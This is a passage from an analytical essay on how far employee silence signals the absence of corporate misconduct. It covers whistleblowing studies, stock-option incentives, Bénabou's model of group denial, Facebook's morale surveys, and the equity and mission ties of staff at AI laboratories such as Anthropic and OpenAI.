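If loyalty halved the chance that misconduct would be exposed, from 30% to 15%, an outsider's estimate of the probability of misconduct, given silence, would rise by only about 2.5 percentage points. The outsider can therefore decide how much weight to give employees' silence without first settling whether loyalty keeps them quiet. Unless exposure is very likely, silence is weak evidence against misconduct even when employees have no particular loyalty to the firm.

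The 54% row uses the rate at which federal witnesses reported. It doesn't apply when a journalist or regulator is judging a firm that seems quiet from outside, because most reports stay inside the organization. Bergemann and Aven note that external reports are rare and usually follow a failed internal report. The 54% might apply for a board member who sees every internal complaint, if there was only one witness.

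Silence is stronger evidence against misconduct when there are more witnesses, but only if they decide separately whether to speak. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance of misconduct, and that ten employees would know about it, each with a 5% chance of telling the outsider. If they decide independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one will talk, so hearing nothing lowers the outsider's estimate to 13%. If they all follow the same respected manager, they may all speak or all stay silent. The chance that anyone talks is then only 5%, and hearing nothing lowers the estimate only to 19%. Strong shared loyalty could make silence less informative in this way even if it didn't make the average employee less likely to speak.

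Allowing for false reports barely changes how much an outsider can learn from silence. If staff falsely accused 5% of innocent firms and still exposed misconduct at 30% of guilty ones, silence would lower the chance of misconduct from 20% to about 16%, while an accusation would raise it to 60%. An outsider therefore learns much more from one accusation than from silence, even though four in ten accusations in this example are false.

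### What different patterns of complaints suggest

The normative conflict model would lead us to expect many internal complaints and no external ones from loyal employees who think the firm can be improved. This pattern is a fairly good sign if the firm fixes the problems, since employees then have little reason to report them outside. But it could also mean that employees are still waiting for an answer, or that they won't expose the firm even after it has ignored them. The number of complaints doesn't show which is true, so an outsider should ask to see what happened to a sample of them, including how long the firm took to respond, what it changed, and whether the people who complained still work there.

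A large firm with neither internal complaints nor whistleblowing should worry an outsider more than one with a moderate number of internal complaints. A year without complaints is unremarkable at a firm with twelve employees, but if the federal figures applied to a firm with 1,000, about 90 employees would notice something illegal or wasteful each year, and between 40 and 50 would report it. Several might report the same incident, and a well-run firm might have much less to report. But having no complaints at all at a firm that size suggests that employees are afraid, that they have come to see the misconduct as normal, or that managers don't write complaints down. An outsider could ask a few employees to describe the last time somebody objected to a decision. If they can describe several arguments that never reached the official record, people may be settling problems among themselves, as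 Anvari's students preferred to do with friends.

Sometimes the only people who complain about a firm are those who have left it. Some of them have a grudge. Others may have cared enough to object and left when nobody listened, or kept quiet until the firm could no longer fire them. Current staff may have other reasons for silence, such as weak legal protection or stock options they would lose by leaving. It helps to find out whether the former employees raised the same concerns while they still worked there, because an email sent to a manager two years before a dismissal is hard to explain as resentment over it.

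## Allowing for the employee's financial stake

Employees who own part of their employer lose money when it gets into trouble, whether or not they feel attached to it. The sales manager at the pesticide manufacturer, whose stock options are worth more than her house, has a reason to play down the trial in which the spray killed bees, even though she would happily work elsewhere. If the toxicologist held the same options, she would have both money and attachment as reasons, and an outsider who heard her defend the spray could not tell how much each contributed. Telling them apart matters because a firm can change how it pays people more easily than how they feel about it. Money may also matter more than attachment, since self-interest was the better predictor of misconduct on a firm's behalf in the pooled research by Steele and colleagues.

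An employee may own shares outright. She may also hold restricted stock, which she can't sell until it vests (becomes fully hers) and usually loses if she leaves before then. Or she may hold options, which let her buy shares later at a fixed price. Exercising an option makes money only if the market price is above that price.

### What a disclosure could cost

Suppose an engineer has $4 million in vested shares and $2 million in unvested shares, as a long-serving employee of an AI laboratory might. She is considering telling a regulator about a hazard her firm has hidden. She expects the news to cut the share price by 10%, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the firm will fire her, which would make her forfeit the unvested shares.

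The price fall would cost her $0.6 million. Her unvested shares would then be worth $1.8 million, and a 50% chance of losing them adds an expected loss of $0.9 million. Her total expected loss from disclosure is therefore $1.5 million, a quarter of her holding, before any lost salary or legal fees. The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the last row.

| Situation | Expected cost of disclosing |
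|---|---|
| As described | $1.5 million |
| She can report anonymously, with no risk of dismissal | $0.6 million |
| All $6 million has already vested | $0.6 million |
| She sold her vested shares before she learned of the hazard | $1.1 million |
| There is a 60% chance that the news will come out anyway | $1.14 million |
| The same 60% chance, but a late scandal would halve the share price | She gains $0.3 million |

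Unvested shares are a third of her holding but account for $1.1 million of the $1.5 million. An outsider asking about an employee's stake should therefore ask how much of it she would lose if the firm dismissed her.

The last row shows that a large stake can also be a reason to speak up. If a hidden problem is likely to surface and will do more damage the longer it stays hidden, an owner should want it disclosed early. A stake gives her the strongest reason for silence when she expects nobody else to find out.

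These figures leave out any attachment to the firm, which could make her either more or less willing to speak.

### Stock options at firms that misreported

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, examined whether companies use stock options to keep their staff quiet. They studied 784 shareholder lawsuits over alleged financial misreporting at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. Misreporting usually inflates the share price, so employees with options profit while it lasts. CFO, a trade publication for finance executives, gives the main figures for options granted to the rank and file (employees below the top executives).

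| Group of firms | Options granted, as a share of all the firm's shares |
|---|---|
| Misreporting firms | 2.49% |
| Control firms | 1.62% |
| Misreporting firms where no employee blew the whistle | 2.44% |
| Misreporting firms where an employee did | 1.37% |

The two pairs of figures must cover different periods or sets of firms, because an overall average can't be higher than the averages of both its parts. Call and colleagues also found that misreporting firms granted more options during the alleged misreporting than in other years. Fortune (2017) reports that the increase was 14%, much less than the 54% gap between misreporting and control firms in the table, so part of that gap may reflect lasting differences between the two groups.

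Call and colleagues concluded that firms discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a reason to stay quiet. In *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, a reply published in the same issue, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. He wanted further research to rule out other explanations and establish what motivated the employees.

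One reason to doubt this explanation is the size of the grants. Suppose a firm has 100 million shares and 5,000 rank-and-file employees. The difference between 2.49% and 1.62% comes to 870,000 options, or 174 for each employee. If the share price ends up $10 above the fixed price, each employee makes an extra $1,740, which seems like little reason to stay silent about a fraud. The explanation would be more plausible if the options went mainly to the few people who knew about the fraud, but company-wide totals don't show who received them.

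Fast-growing firms also tend to be short of cash, so they pay in options, and they are under pressure to report more growth than they have. This could link options to misreporting even if no manager thought about whistleblowers. The sample also contains only firms that somebody sued, so it would miss a firm where options silenced everyone and nobody outside noticed the fraud. The study compares firms where an employee spoke up with firms that were caught in some other way.

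Later research answers part of Sloan's objection. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when firms increased rank-and-file options, they also managed their earnings more. They did this through business decisions, such as cutting useful spending to raise a quarter's profit, rather than by adjusting accounting estimates. The link was stronger where the options probably gave employees a larger incentive and weaker where others monitored the firm more closely. Neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained it. But the study concerns how employees run the business, and someone who helps to raise a quarter's profit in this way might still report a fraud.

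The same research also suggests that monitors pay more attention to financial reporting when ordinary employees receive a lot of equity, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019). If so, monitors might catch more violations at firms that grant many options, and those firms would be overrepresented among the ones that shareholders sue.

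Records of individual grants would allow a better test. If firms use grants to buy silence, employees in the accounting department should receive unusually large ones once misreporting begins, while employees who could know nothing about it should not. Researchers could also use the mid-2000s change in US accounting rules, which firms did not choose. The new rules made companies count options as an expense, and many cut their grants. If options had been keeping people quiet, whistleblowing should have risen most at the misreporting firms that had relied on them most.

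### Experiments on pay and reporting fraud

Experiments can vary an employee's pay while keeping the misconduct the same, but participants only say what they would do. Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers’ Decisions*, compared restricted stock with shares that managers were free to sell. Restricted stock made managers more likely to report when whistleblowers could earn large rewards, but without such rewards it could make whistleblowing systems less effective.

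A manager who is free to sell her stock can avoid the loss from a fall in its price only by selling before anyone reports the fraud, so she has a reason to delay reporting it. A manager with restricted stock can't sell, so she will bear that loss if the fraud comes to light, but a large reward for reporting may make up for it. On this reading, an outsider can't predict how a financial stake will affect an employee's decision without knowing what she could gain by reporting.

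In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson ran an experiment with 211 people who had received stock options at work. Participants read about a department manager who discovers that her superior is disguising expenses as assets to inflate profits. Options make up about 80% of her yearly pay. The researchers varied when the first quarter of the options vests and whether the fixed price at which she can buy shares is below or above the market price of $30. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous website.

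| | Fixed price of $20 (profitable) | Fixed price of $40 (unprofitable) |
|---|---|---|
| First options vest tomorrow | 6.04 | 5.45 |
| First options vest in four years | 5.49 | 5.80 |

The most willing group had the most money within reach. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that these participants saw clearly what they had to lose and wanted to stop the damage. But the evidence for any pattern is weak. The timing and price of the options together accounted for less than 2% of the variation in answers. The researchers' one-sided test gives a 3% probability of a result like this arising by chance, but their hypothesis didn't specify a direction, and the usual two-sided test gives about 7%. The draft also carries a notice that it is being substantially revised.

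A comparison group of 216 employees, who were not supposed to have this kind of pay, averaged 5.85, while the option holders averaged 5.69. The difference was not statistically significant, and Scheetz and colleagues took this as support for Sloan. But 57% of the comparison group said they had held stock options at some point, so the two groups may not have differed enough to reveal an effect.

About 65% of participants whose options were about to vest said they would sell their stock after discovering the fraud, and most participants recognized this as insider trading. Their answers did not depend on whether the options were profitable, even though exercising an option to buy at $40 loses money when the share is worth $30. Participants may have been reacting to the general idea of getting rid of their stock rather than working out what the options were worth. Those who said they would sell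 were neither more nor less likely to say they would report the fraud.

In a follow-up study, *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022), a longer vesting period was associated with more whistleblowing at public companies but less at private ones. Shares in a private company are often hard to sell even after they vest, which might explain part of the difference. The experiments so far don't support a general rule that employees with more equity are less likely to report misconduct.

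### How a stake could change what an employee believes

The employee discussed so far knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. A financial stake might also keep her from recognizing the truth, and anonymity wouldn't help with that. Akerlof and Dickens's worker talked herself out of her fear without help from colleagues. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013), a paper in economic theory, shows how colleagues can make denial more attractive to one another.

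In his model, everyone at a firm receives the same news about a shared project. Each person either accepts the news or finds a way to ignore it, and then decides whether to keep working on the project. Each person's eventual payoff is

*payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × colleagues' average effort]*

A person's effort is 1 if she continues and 0 if she stops, and continuing has a cost, *c*. The project's value, *θ*, is positive if the news is good and may be negative if the news is bad, in which case further work does harm. A share *α* of the payoff depends on her own effort, and the rest depends on her colleagues.

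While people wait for an outcome, they also enjoy hoping for a good one and suffer from dreading a bad one. Bénabou models this by adding to a person's utility *s* times the payoff she expects. If *s* is zero, she gains nothing from false hope and has no reason to deceive herself.

For example, suppose *θ* is 10 after good news and −10 after bad news, continuing costs 1, *α* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.25. Suppose also that an employee who ignores bad news convinces herself completely. The table shows her total payoff after bad news.

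| | She faces the facts | She ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Her colleagues face the facts | 0 | −0.5 |
| Her colleagues ignore them | −10 | −8.5 |

If her colleagues stop work, she is better off stopping too. Denial would give her hope worth 2.5, but she would lose 1 in effort and 2 from the harm her work does, for a total of −0.5. If her colleagues carry on, she loses 8 from their work whatever she does. Facing this adds 2 in dread, for a total of −10. If she ignores the news, she loses 10 on the project and 1 in effort but gains 2.5 in hope, for a total of −8.5. Denial is now the better choice for her, although everyone would be much better off if they all faced the facts.

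Colleagues' denial encourages her own only if *θ* is negative after bad news. If the project is merely disappointing, so that more work still does some good, her colleagues' optimism improves her prospects and makes the truth easier to accept. People who know that they tend to dismiss bad news also get less comfort from hope, because they can't quite trust it. For them, Bénabou derives a stricter condition for realism and denial each to be self-sustaining at some value of *s*:

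*(1 − q) × (θ after good news − θ after bad news) < (1 − α) × (−θ after bad news)*

Here *q* is the probability, before any news arrives, that the news will be good. If *q* is 80%, the left side is 4 and the right side is 8, so the condition holds. If *α* were 0.7, the right side would be 3 and the condition would fail. Group denial is therefore most likely where people depend heavily on one another's decisions and where a project will probably succeed but could do serious harm.

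Bénabou also applies the model to investors who can't sell their holdings until the outcome is known, roughly like employees with unvested stock. The value of hope then grows with the number of shares. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if all is well and $40 if not, and that *s* is 0.05. An employee with 1,000 shares gains comfort worth $3,000 by believing the higher figure, while one with 50,000 shares gains comfort worth $150,000. If ignoring the bad news would cause either to make a $20,000 mistake, such as buying more shares, only the larger holder is better off ignoring it. An employee who could sell would have a reason to learn the truth early, although trading on it might be illegal.

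Some of Bénabou's examples suggest that people hold on to company stock even when they can sell. Enron's employees had an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and he writes that most never moved their money out, although they could have at nearly any point. At the investment bank Bear Stearns, employees held 30% of the bank's stock until the last day. Employees at both firms may have been in denial, but some may have been badly informed or slow to act.

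When Bénabou wrote, there was no formal study of this kind of thinking across a whole firm, so he relied on case studies and research about individuals. He cites an experiment by Guy Mayraz in which participants learned that they would be buyers or sellers at a future price. Their forecasts of that price differed according to what they stood to gain, even though accurate forecasts earned money. Bénabou also cites a study which found that managers who worked on mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts of other industries were. This suggests that the managers believed what their industry was telling its customers. Neither study shows that denial spreads from one colleague to another.

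If Bénabou is right, employees should tend to adopt their leaders' realism or denial, because a leader's mistakes hurt employees much more than an employee's mistakes hurt the leader. So when a chief executive and ten engineers with unvested stock express the same optimism, an outsider may learn little more from all of them than from the chief executive alone.

### When owning shares creates attachment

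A financial stake may also strengthen an employee's attachment to the firm, which makes it harder for an outsider to separate the two. Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks described "psychological ownership" in 2001 as the feeling that something is one's own. They argued that it grows when people control a thing, come to know it intimately, or put a lot of themselves into it. Psychological ownership differs from identification, because an employee may think of the firm as hers without thinking of it as part of who she is, but the two could easily grow together.

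Legal ownership isn't enough to produce a feeling of ownership. An accountant may own shares in a hundred companies through a pension fund without feeling that any of them is his, while a research engineer who has built half of her firm's product may feel that the firm is hers without owning any of it. In an earlier paper, Pierce and other colleagues suggested that employee ownership affects attitudes most when it comes with information about the firm and a say in how it is run. Shares alone might therefore do little for an employee's attachment to the firm.

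If equity raises identification, researchers can easily underestimate its effect on employees' judgments. Suppose that each $1 million of stock directly raises an employee's rating of her firm's safety by 0.10 points and also raises her identification score by 0.2 points. If each point of identification adds 0.3 points to the rating, the stock adds another 0.06 points through identification, for a total of 0.16. A study that compares employees with equal identification would find only the direct 0.10. Selling the shares might not remove the other 0.06, since an employee may stay attached to a firm long after she sells.

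Attachment to a firm can also increase an employee's financial stake in it. People who believe in a firm are more willing to accept shares in place of salary, and they may be slower to sell. The largest holders in a survey would then be the most attached, even if owning shares had never changed anyone's feelings.

### How stake and attachment might combine

An employee with both a large stake and a strong attachment might be much less reliable than one with either alone, or only slightly less. The next table uses invented figures for the chance that an employee who knows about a serious hazard would keep quiet when an inspector asks.

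| | If the effects add | If they multiply | If one makes the other redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake, weak attachment | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Strong attachment only | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Large stake only | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Both | 55% | 70% | 40% |

The effects of a financial stake and of attachment to the employer might add up if some employees stay quiet for the money and others out of loyalty. They might multiply if attachment gives an employee with a financial motive an excuse, so that she can tell herself she is protecting her colleagues when she is protecting her own shares. If she would already stay silent for the money, her attachment may make no further difference.

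Bénabou's model allows for more than one of these patterns. He notes that social identity, like a joint project, can tie people's fortunes together, so both work through *α*. In the numerical example, when colleagues are in denial, an employee does better to join them in it once more than 68% of her payoff depends on them. If her shares bring that figure to 60% and her attachment to the firm raises it to 75%, she ignores the facts only because she has both. If her shares alone bring it to 80%, she ignores the facts with or without attachment. On this view, attachment would matter most among employees with moderate financial stakes.

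Little direct evidence distinguishes these patterns. The company records that Call and colleagues used do not show how employees felt about their firms, and Scheetz and colleagues measured self-interest but not identification. Umphress and colleagues came closer. They found that identification led to misconduct mainly among employees who believed that favors should be returned. That looks like multiplication if those employees expected a reward, but the researchers did not measure their financial stakes.

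In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) varied financial rewards and social pressure in a laboratory experiment. The rewards made participants considerably more likely to report lawbreaking that benefited their firm at the public's expense. They did not substantially weaken the effect of expecting others' approval or disapproval, so the two effects were closer to additive than redundant. But being paid to report may not have the same effect as owning shares that lose value when someone reports, and worrying about others' opinions is not the same as identifying with a firm.

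Loyalty seems to matter even without a financial stake. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a survey of US federal employees, who can't own shares in their employer. Those who cared more about loyalty were less likely to have reported wrongdoing, or to expect that they would. The survey measured how much people value loyalty in general rather than how strongly they identify with their agency, so it supports only a modest conclusion.

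To tell the patterns apart, researchers would need employees of all four kinds in the table. Detached employees with large stakes and devoted employees with none may be hard to find if stake and attachment usually go together. Suppose a study includes 1,000 employees but only 50 of each of these two kinds, with the rest split evenly between the other two. Its estimate of how far the combined effect departs from simple addition would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, which is larger than the 15 points by which multiplication and redundancy each differ from simple addition in the table.

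A better approach would be to find a change in employees' stakes that is unrelated to their feelings. For example, some employees may join just before a jump in the share price and others just after it, leaving similar people with very different holdings. Researchers could measure identification before the jump, later ask both groups about hazards, and check their answers against the firm's records. They could also question the same employees before and after they sell shares. If the answers became more critical soon after the sale while identification stayed the same, money would be the more likely explanation for the earlier praise.

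### Pride and share price at Facebook

Ordinary company data rarely allow such a clear comparison. In 2018, Facebook's employees became less proud of the company and its share price fell, but it is hard to tell how closely the two were connected.

Nearly 29,000 employees answered an internal survey that autumn, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Fox News' *Facebook morale takes a tumble along with stock price*. The table combines figures from that article and AlphaStreet's *Survey reveals low employee morale at Facebook*.

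| Employees who said that | Autumn 2017 | Autumn 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| They were optimistic about Facebook's future | 84% | 52% |
| They were proud to work there | 87% | 70% |
| Facebook was making the world better | 72% | 53% |

In mid-November, the day after some employees' stock vested, Fortune's *Facebook Morale Suffers Another Hit as Shares Drop* (2018) reported that Facebook's shares had fallen 34% from their July peak. Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that the falling price had hurt morale among people who received much of their pay in stock.

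But much else had gone wrong. In March the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users. The Hill's *Internal poll* also lists a breach affecting 30 million users, accusations that Myanmar's military had used the platform to spread propaganda, and the departure of nearly a dozen prominent employees and executives. Any of these events could have made a devoted employee less proud even if she owned no shares. They could also have lowered the share price, so price and pride could have fallen together without either affecting the other.

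The timing is weak evidence that the scandals, rather than the share price, lowered employees' optimism. Gizmodo reports that optimism had already dropped to about 67% in April, so roughly half of the year's decline came before the shares peaked in July. However, the shares had also fallen sharply in March after the Cambridge Analytica news, before recovering, and employees who answered in April may have had that loss in mind.

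A single comment can mix the two motives. Fortune quotes an anonymous employee who was exhausted from cleaning up after careless mistakes that had made the people responsible "so, so rich". The employee had joined long after the company went public in 2012 and missed the largest gains, and could have been angry about the mistakes, the money, or both.

Facebook could have learned more by comparing employees who faced the same scandals but had different financial stakes in the company. Someone hired in 2012 still had large gains in November 2018, while a stock grant priced at the July peak had lost a third of its value. If pride had fallen equally in both groups, the share price would probably have mattered little. A larger fall in pride among recent hires would suggest that the share price mattered more, though they may also have been less attached to the company to begin with.

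A later survey shows that employees' opinion of the company could fall without a fall in the share price. In October 2020, 51% of more than 49,000 employees thought Facebook was having a positive impact on the world, according to Inverse's *Facebook employees aren't impressed with its election preparation*. The New York Times put the figure at roughly three quarters earlier that year and reported that pride had also fallen. Facebook's shares were worth more that October than in January, so employees' holdings had grown in value even as their opinion of the company fell. But this was Facebook's own survey, and employees might have been more guarded with a regulator or a reporter, whose findings could have lowered the share price.

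## What AI laboratory staff own and what ties them to their employers

Facebook's employees held stock in a company that had been public for six years. At AI laboratories, which develop the most capable general AI models, many employees hold stock that has multiplied in value within two years, and some could not sell it when they wanted to. OpenAI and Anthropic recruit people to a mission as well as a job, so attachment may be strong there too.

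### How much staff own

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held a combined $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, but holdings vary widely. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* repeats estimates that CNN took from a marketplace for private shares.

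| Estimated holding | Employees | Share of workforce |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 million | About 5,100 | 96% |
| More than $10 million | About 2,800 | 53% |
| More than $100 million | Nearly 600 | 11% |

If these estimates are right, the median employee held a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the average. The average may include the seven founders, whose stakes would raise it considerably. None of these figures comes from Anthropic, and they don't show how much of an employee's holding has vested.

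When someone joined probably explains much of the variation. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* lists what investors paid per share in successive funding rounds, adjusted for a later stock split. The last three rows of the table come from reports on the listing.

| Date | Event | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Funding round | $5.61 |
| September 2025 | Funding round | $14.10 |
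| February 2026 | Funding round | $25.91 |
| April 2026 | Sale by staff | $25.91 |
| May 2026 | Funding round | $58.90 |
| November 18, 2026 | Offer price | $83.00 |
| November 19, 2026 | First day's close | $97.17 |
| November 20, 2026 | Second day's close | $88.30 |

Suppose Anthropic had granted an engineer $500,000 of stock at the March 2025 price. At the offer price, it would be worth $7.4 million. By early December, the shares stood at about $120, 45% above the offer price, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Her stock would have gained about $2.9 million in the two weeks after the second day's close, which is given in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

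The best-known figure for OpenAI is its average stock-based pay, which was $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). That was about six times the average at Google before it went public, adjusted for inflation. The figure measures yearly pay rather than what employees own, so an OpenAI employee who has received such grants for three years could own far more than $4.5 million if she kept them while the price rose, or much less if she sold.

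Many staff have sold shares. By June 2026, OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years, which paid its employees more than $9 billion, according to a report in The Information summarized in HR Reporter's *AI liquidity*. In August the company bought back about $7 billion more in shares (Rahmoune, 2026, *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*). Former employees could take part, and no outside investors were involved (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд*). The buyback price valued OpenAI at $852 billion, while its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion.

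Reports disagree about some of these valuations because only some reports include the money investors have just put in. HR Reporter gives Anthropic's valuation in spring 2026 as $900 billion, while Protos gives $965 billion, and the difference is the $65 billion that Anthropic raised. The same distinction probably explains why HR Reporter values OpenAI at $730 billion in March, while the buyback used a valuation of $852 billion.

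By contrast, researchers at Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, and at Meta typically receive shares in a large company that has been public for years. Those shares are easier to sell, and their price depends on advertising and other businesses as well as AI. Suppose a scandal halves the value of a company's AI work. An employee's shares would lose 50% if AI made up all of the company's value, but 10% if it made up a fifth.

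xAI is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. That listing reportedly created about 4,400 millionaires in a workforce of about 22,000, or 20%, compared with Anthropic's estimated 96%. But many SpaceX employees build rockets and satellites, so the figure reveals little about what xAI's researchers own.

### Which terms bind employees most

Vesting is the most familiar way to tie an employee to a firm, but on its own it may not hold a skilled AI researcher for long, because rivals compete to hire such people and can replace the shares they forfeit by leaving. An investor quoted by Fore said research scientists at a well-funded startup typically receive stock grants of $2 million to $4 million.

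A steep rise in the share price makes it harder for a rival to replace the unvested shares an employee would lose by leaving. If half of the Anthropic engineer's grant were still unvested at the time of the listing, she would forfeit $3.7 million by leaving, although the company had originally promised her only $250,000 for that half. New grants give employees more to lose. After June 2026 Anthropic's board approved about 91 million restricted stock units, which are promises of shares on vesting. They were worth $5.8 billion, or about $1.1 million per employee if spread evenly.

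At a private company, even vested shares may be worth little to an employee who can't find a permitted buyer. She may also owe tax on them before she can sell any. OpenAI has relied on tender offers, which are organized sales in which it sets the rules. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*, reports the terms of one in late 2024:

- Sellers needed stock units that OpenAI had issued more than two years earlier, which left about 400 current and former employees eligible.
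- Each could sell up to $10 million of vested stock to the Japanese investor SoftBank.
- If sellers offered more than SoftBank wanted, current employees came first. Former employees could be sure of selling only $2 million.

Under these rules, an employee with $10 million in vested shares who resigned before the sale might be sure of selling $8 million less than if she had stayed. She would still own the unsold shares, but she would have to wait for another sale or a listing to sell them. Earlier offers had penalized former employees who joined competitors. In June 2024 OpenAI told staff that current and former employees would be able to participate equally, which is hard to reconcile with the preference it gave current employees six months later.

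In November 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready to list its shares in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Until the company lists, its employees depend heavily on it for chances to sell their shares.

Anthropic's listing allowed its employees to sell shares on a public market, with restrictions. Employees can sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must use a trading plan that sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees.

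The wider restrictions on insiders, known as a lock-up, end in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* calculates from the prospectus that insiders and certain other shareholders could sell up to 1.6 billion shares in the first 76 days. The founders can't sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

Suppose an employee has sold the first 45% of her shares and has $5.5 million left when she learns of a hidden hazard. If disclosure would cut the price by 10%, she stands to lose $550,000. She can't quickly sell before reporting the hazard, which removes one reason to delay. But if she already has a sale scheduled for next month, she has a reason to delay her report until then.

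The trading plans may also make employees better informed. An adviser to Anthropic employees told Business Insider that executives could discuss sensitive information with staff more openly if staff couldn't trade on it at short notice. An employee may therefore know more about the company than an ordinary shareholder does, but be unable to reduce her stake easily.

OpenAI's former exit agreements tied money to speech much more directly. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It withdrew the terms that month and told former employees it would not enforce the promises, except where both sides had agreed not to criticize each other.

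The engineer in the earlier example, with $4 million in vested shares, would lose $400,000 if her disclosure cut the share price by 10%. Under the exit agreements, she would have risked all $4 million, even if her criticism had no effect on the price. The threat could influence her whether or not OpenAI carried it out. It would also have made former employees, who might otherwise be more candid than current staff, less useful as sources for outsiders.

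Much of the stock held by OpenAI's long-serving employees has vested, so the company's control over sales probably binds them more than any other term still in force. At Anthropic, where most employees are recent hires, unvested shares that have risen steeply in value are likely to matter more than control over sales.

### Mission, hiring and personal ties

These employees have more than financial ties to their companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

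In the same prospectus, Anthropic's founders describe commitment to the mission as a competitive advantage that helps them attract talented people, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. The company also lists drifting from the mission as a business risk, because it could damage the culture. OpenAI's job advertisements also emphasize "mission alignment" alongside ability and technical depth, Fore reports.

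A company that hires people who already share its stated purpose may have employees who identify strongly with it from the start, and they could give it too much credit. But if they chose the company because they had compared it with others and found it safer, their praise and their attachment would both have a factual basis.

Attachment to a mission can also lead employees to oppose the company. An employee who joined to make AI safe may tolerate a lot from an employer she thinks is helping, but object more strongly than a detached colleague once she thinks it has stopped. Packer's normative conflict model predicts this kind of dissent. It helps to ask her what the company would have to do to convince her that it had abandoned the mission. If she can name a specific action, an outsider can check whether the company has taken it.

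Anthropic's leaders also have personal ties to one another. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, are siblings. Protos lists both of them, and Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, among the sellers in the April 2026 tender. All seven founders came from OpenAI and still help to lead Anthropic. In the experiments that Batolas and colleagues pooled, people were less willing to report someone they felt close to, so silence from a close group like this would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

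Ordinary staff may not have the same ties to the company as its leaders. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026, so at least four fifths of its staff had joined in the previous 21 months. They may believe in the mission, though some may have joined just because the job offer was excellent, and few have had time to make the company as central to their lives as a founder has.

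### Whether a pledge removes the stake

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, Fore reports, and Forbes estimated in early 2026 that each was worth more than $3.7 billion. A founder who kept the pledge would still have more than $740 million. If the whole fortune were in Anthropic shares, a 10% fall in their price would reduce what the founder kept by more than $74 million.

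Anthropic also encourages its staff to donate. Employees hired before May 17, 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company gives three shares for each one pledged. Those hired later can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one for one. Protos reports that matching the shares employees donated in August 2026 cost Anthropic $2 billion.

The table shows what happens when an early employee with $10 million in vested shares gives the maximum.

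| | If she gives nothing | If she gives half |
|---|---|---|
| Shares she keeps | $10 million | $5 million |
| Shares the charity receives, including the match | $0 | $20 million |
| Her loss if the price then falls 10% | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| The charity's loss if it still holds the shares | $0 | $2 million |

Her personal loss from a scandal has halved, but her favorite cause could now lose $2 million. If she values a dollar for the charity half as much as a dollar of her own, the combined loss would feel like $1.5 million, more than if she had given nothing. The donation reduces her total stake only if she values the charity's dollar at less than 25 cents. But then she would have had no reason to donate, because the four dollars the charity gets for each dollar she gives would be worth less to her than the dollar she gave up. Donating therefore increases the stake of people who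 give because they care about the cause.

Without a match, donating shares transfers a stake to a charity but doesn't increase it. A founder who values a dollar for charity as much as a dollar for personal use has as much reason as before to protect the share price. People may also donate for tax reasons or to be admired, and then the charity's losses may not trouble them much.

Once a charity sells donated shares, their price no longer affects it. An employee whose charity has already sold has no reason to protect the price for that donation's sake, but one who has promised to donate next year still has a reason to hope for a high price. A good cause could also make it easier for her to excuse her silence, since she can tell herself that she is protecting a malaria program and not her own fortune. An outsider assessing a pledge needs to know whether the shares have been donated and whether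 the charity still holds them.

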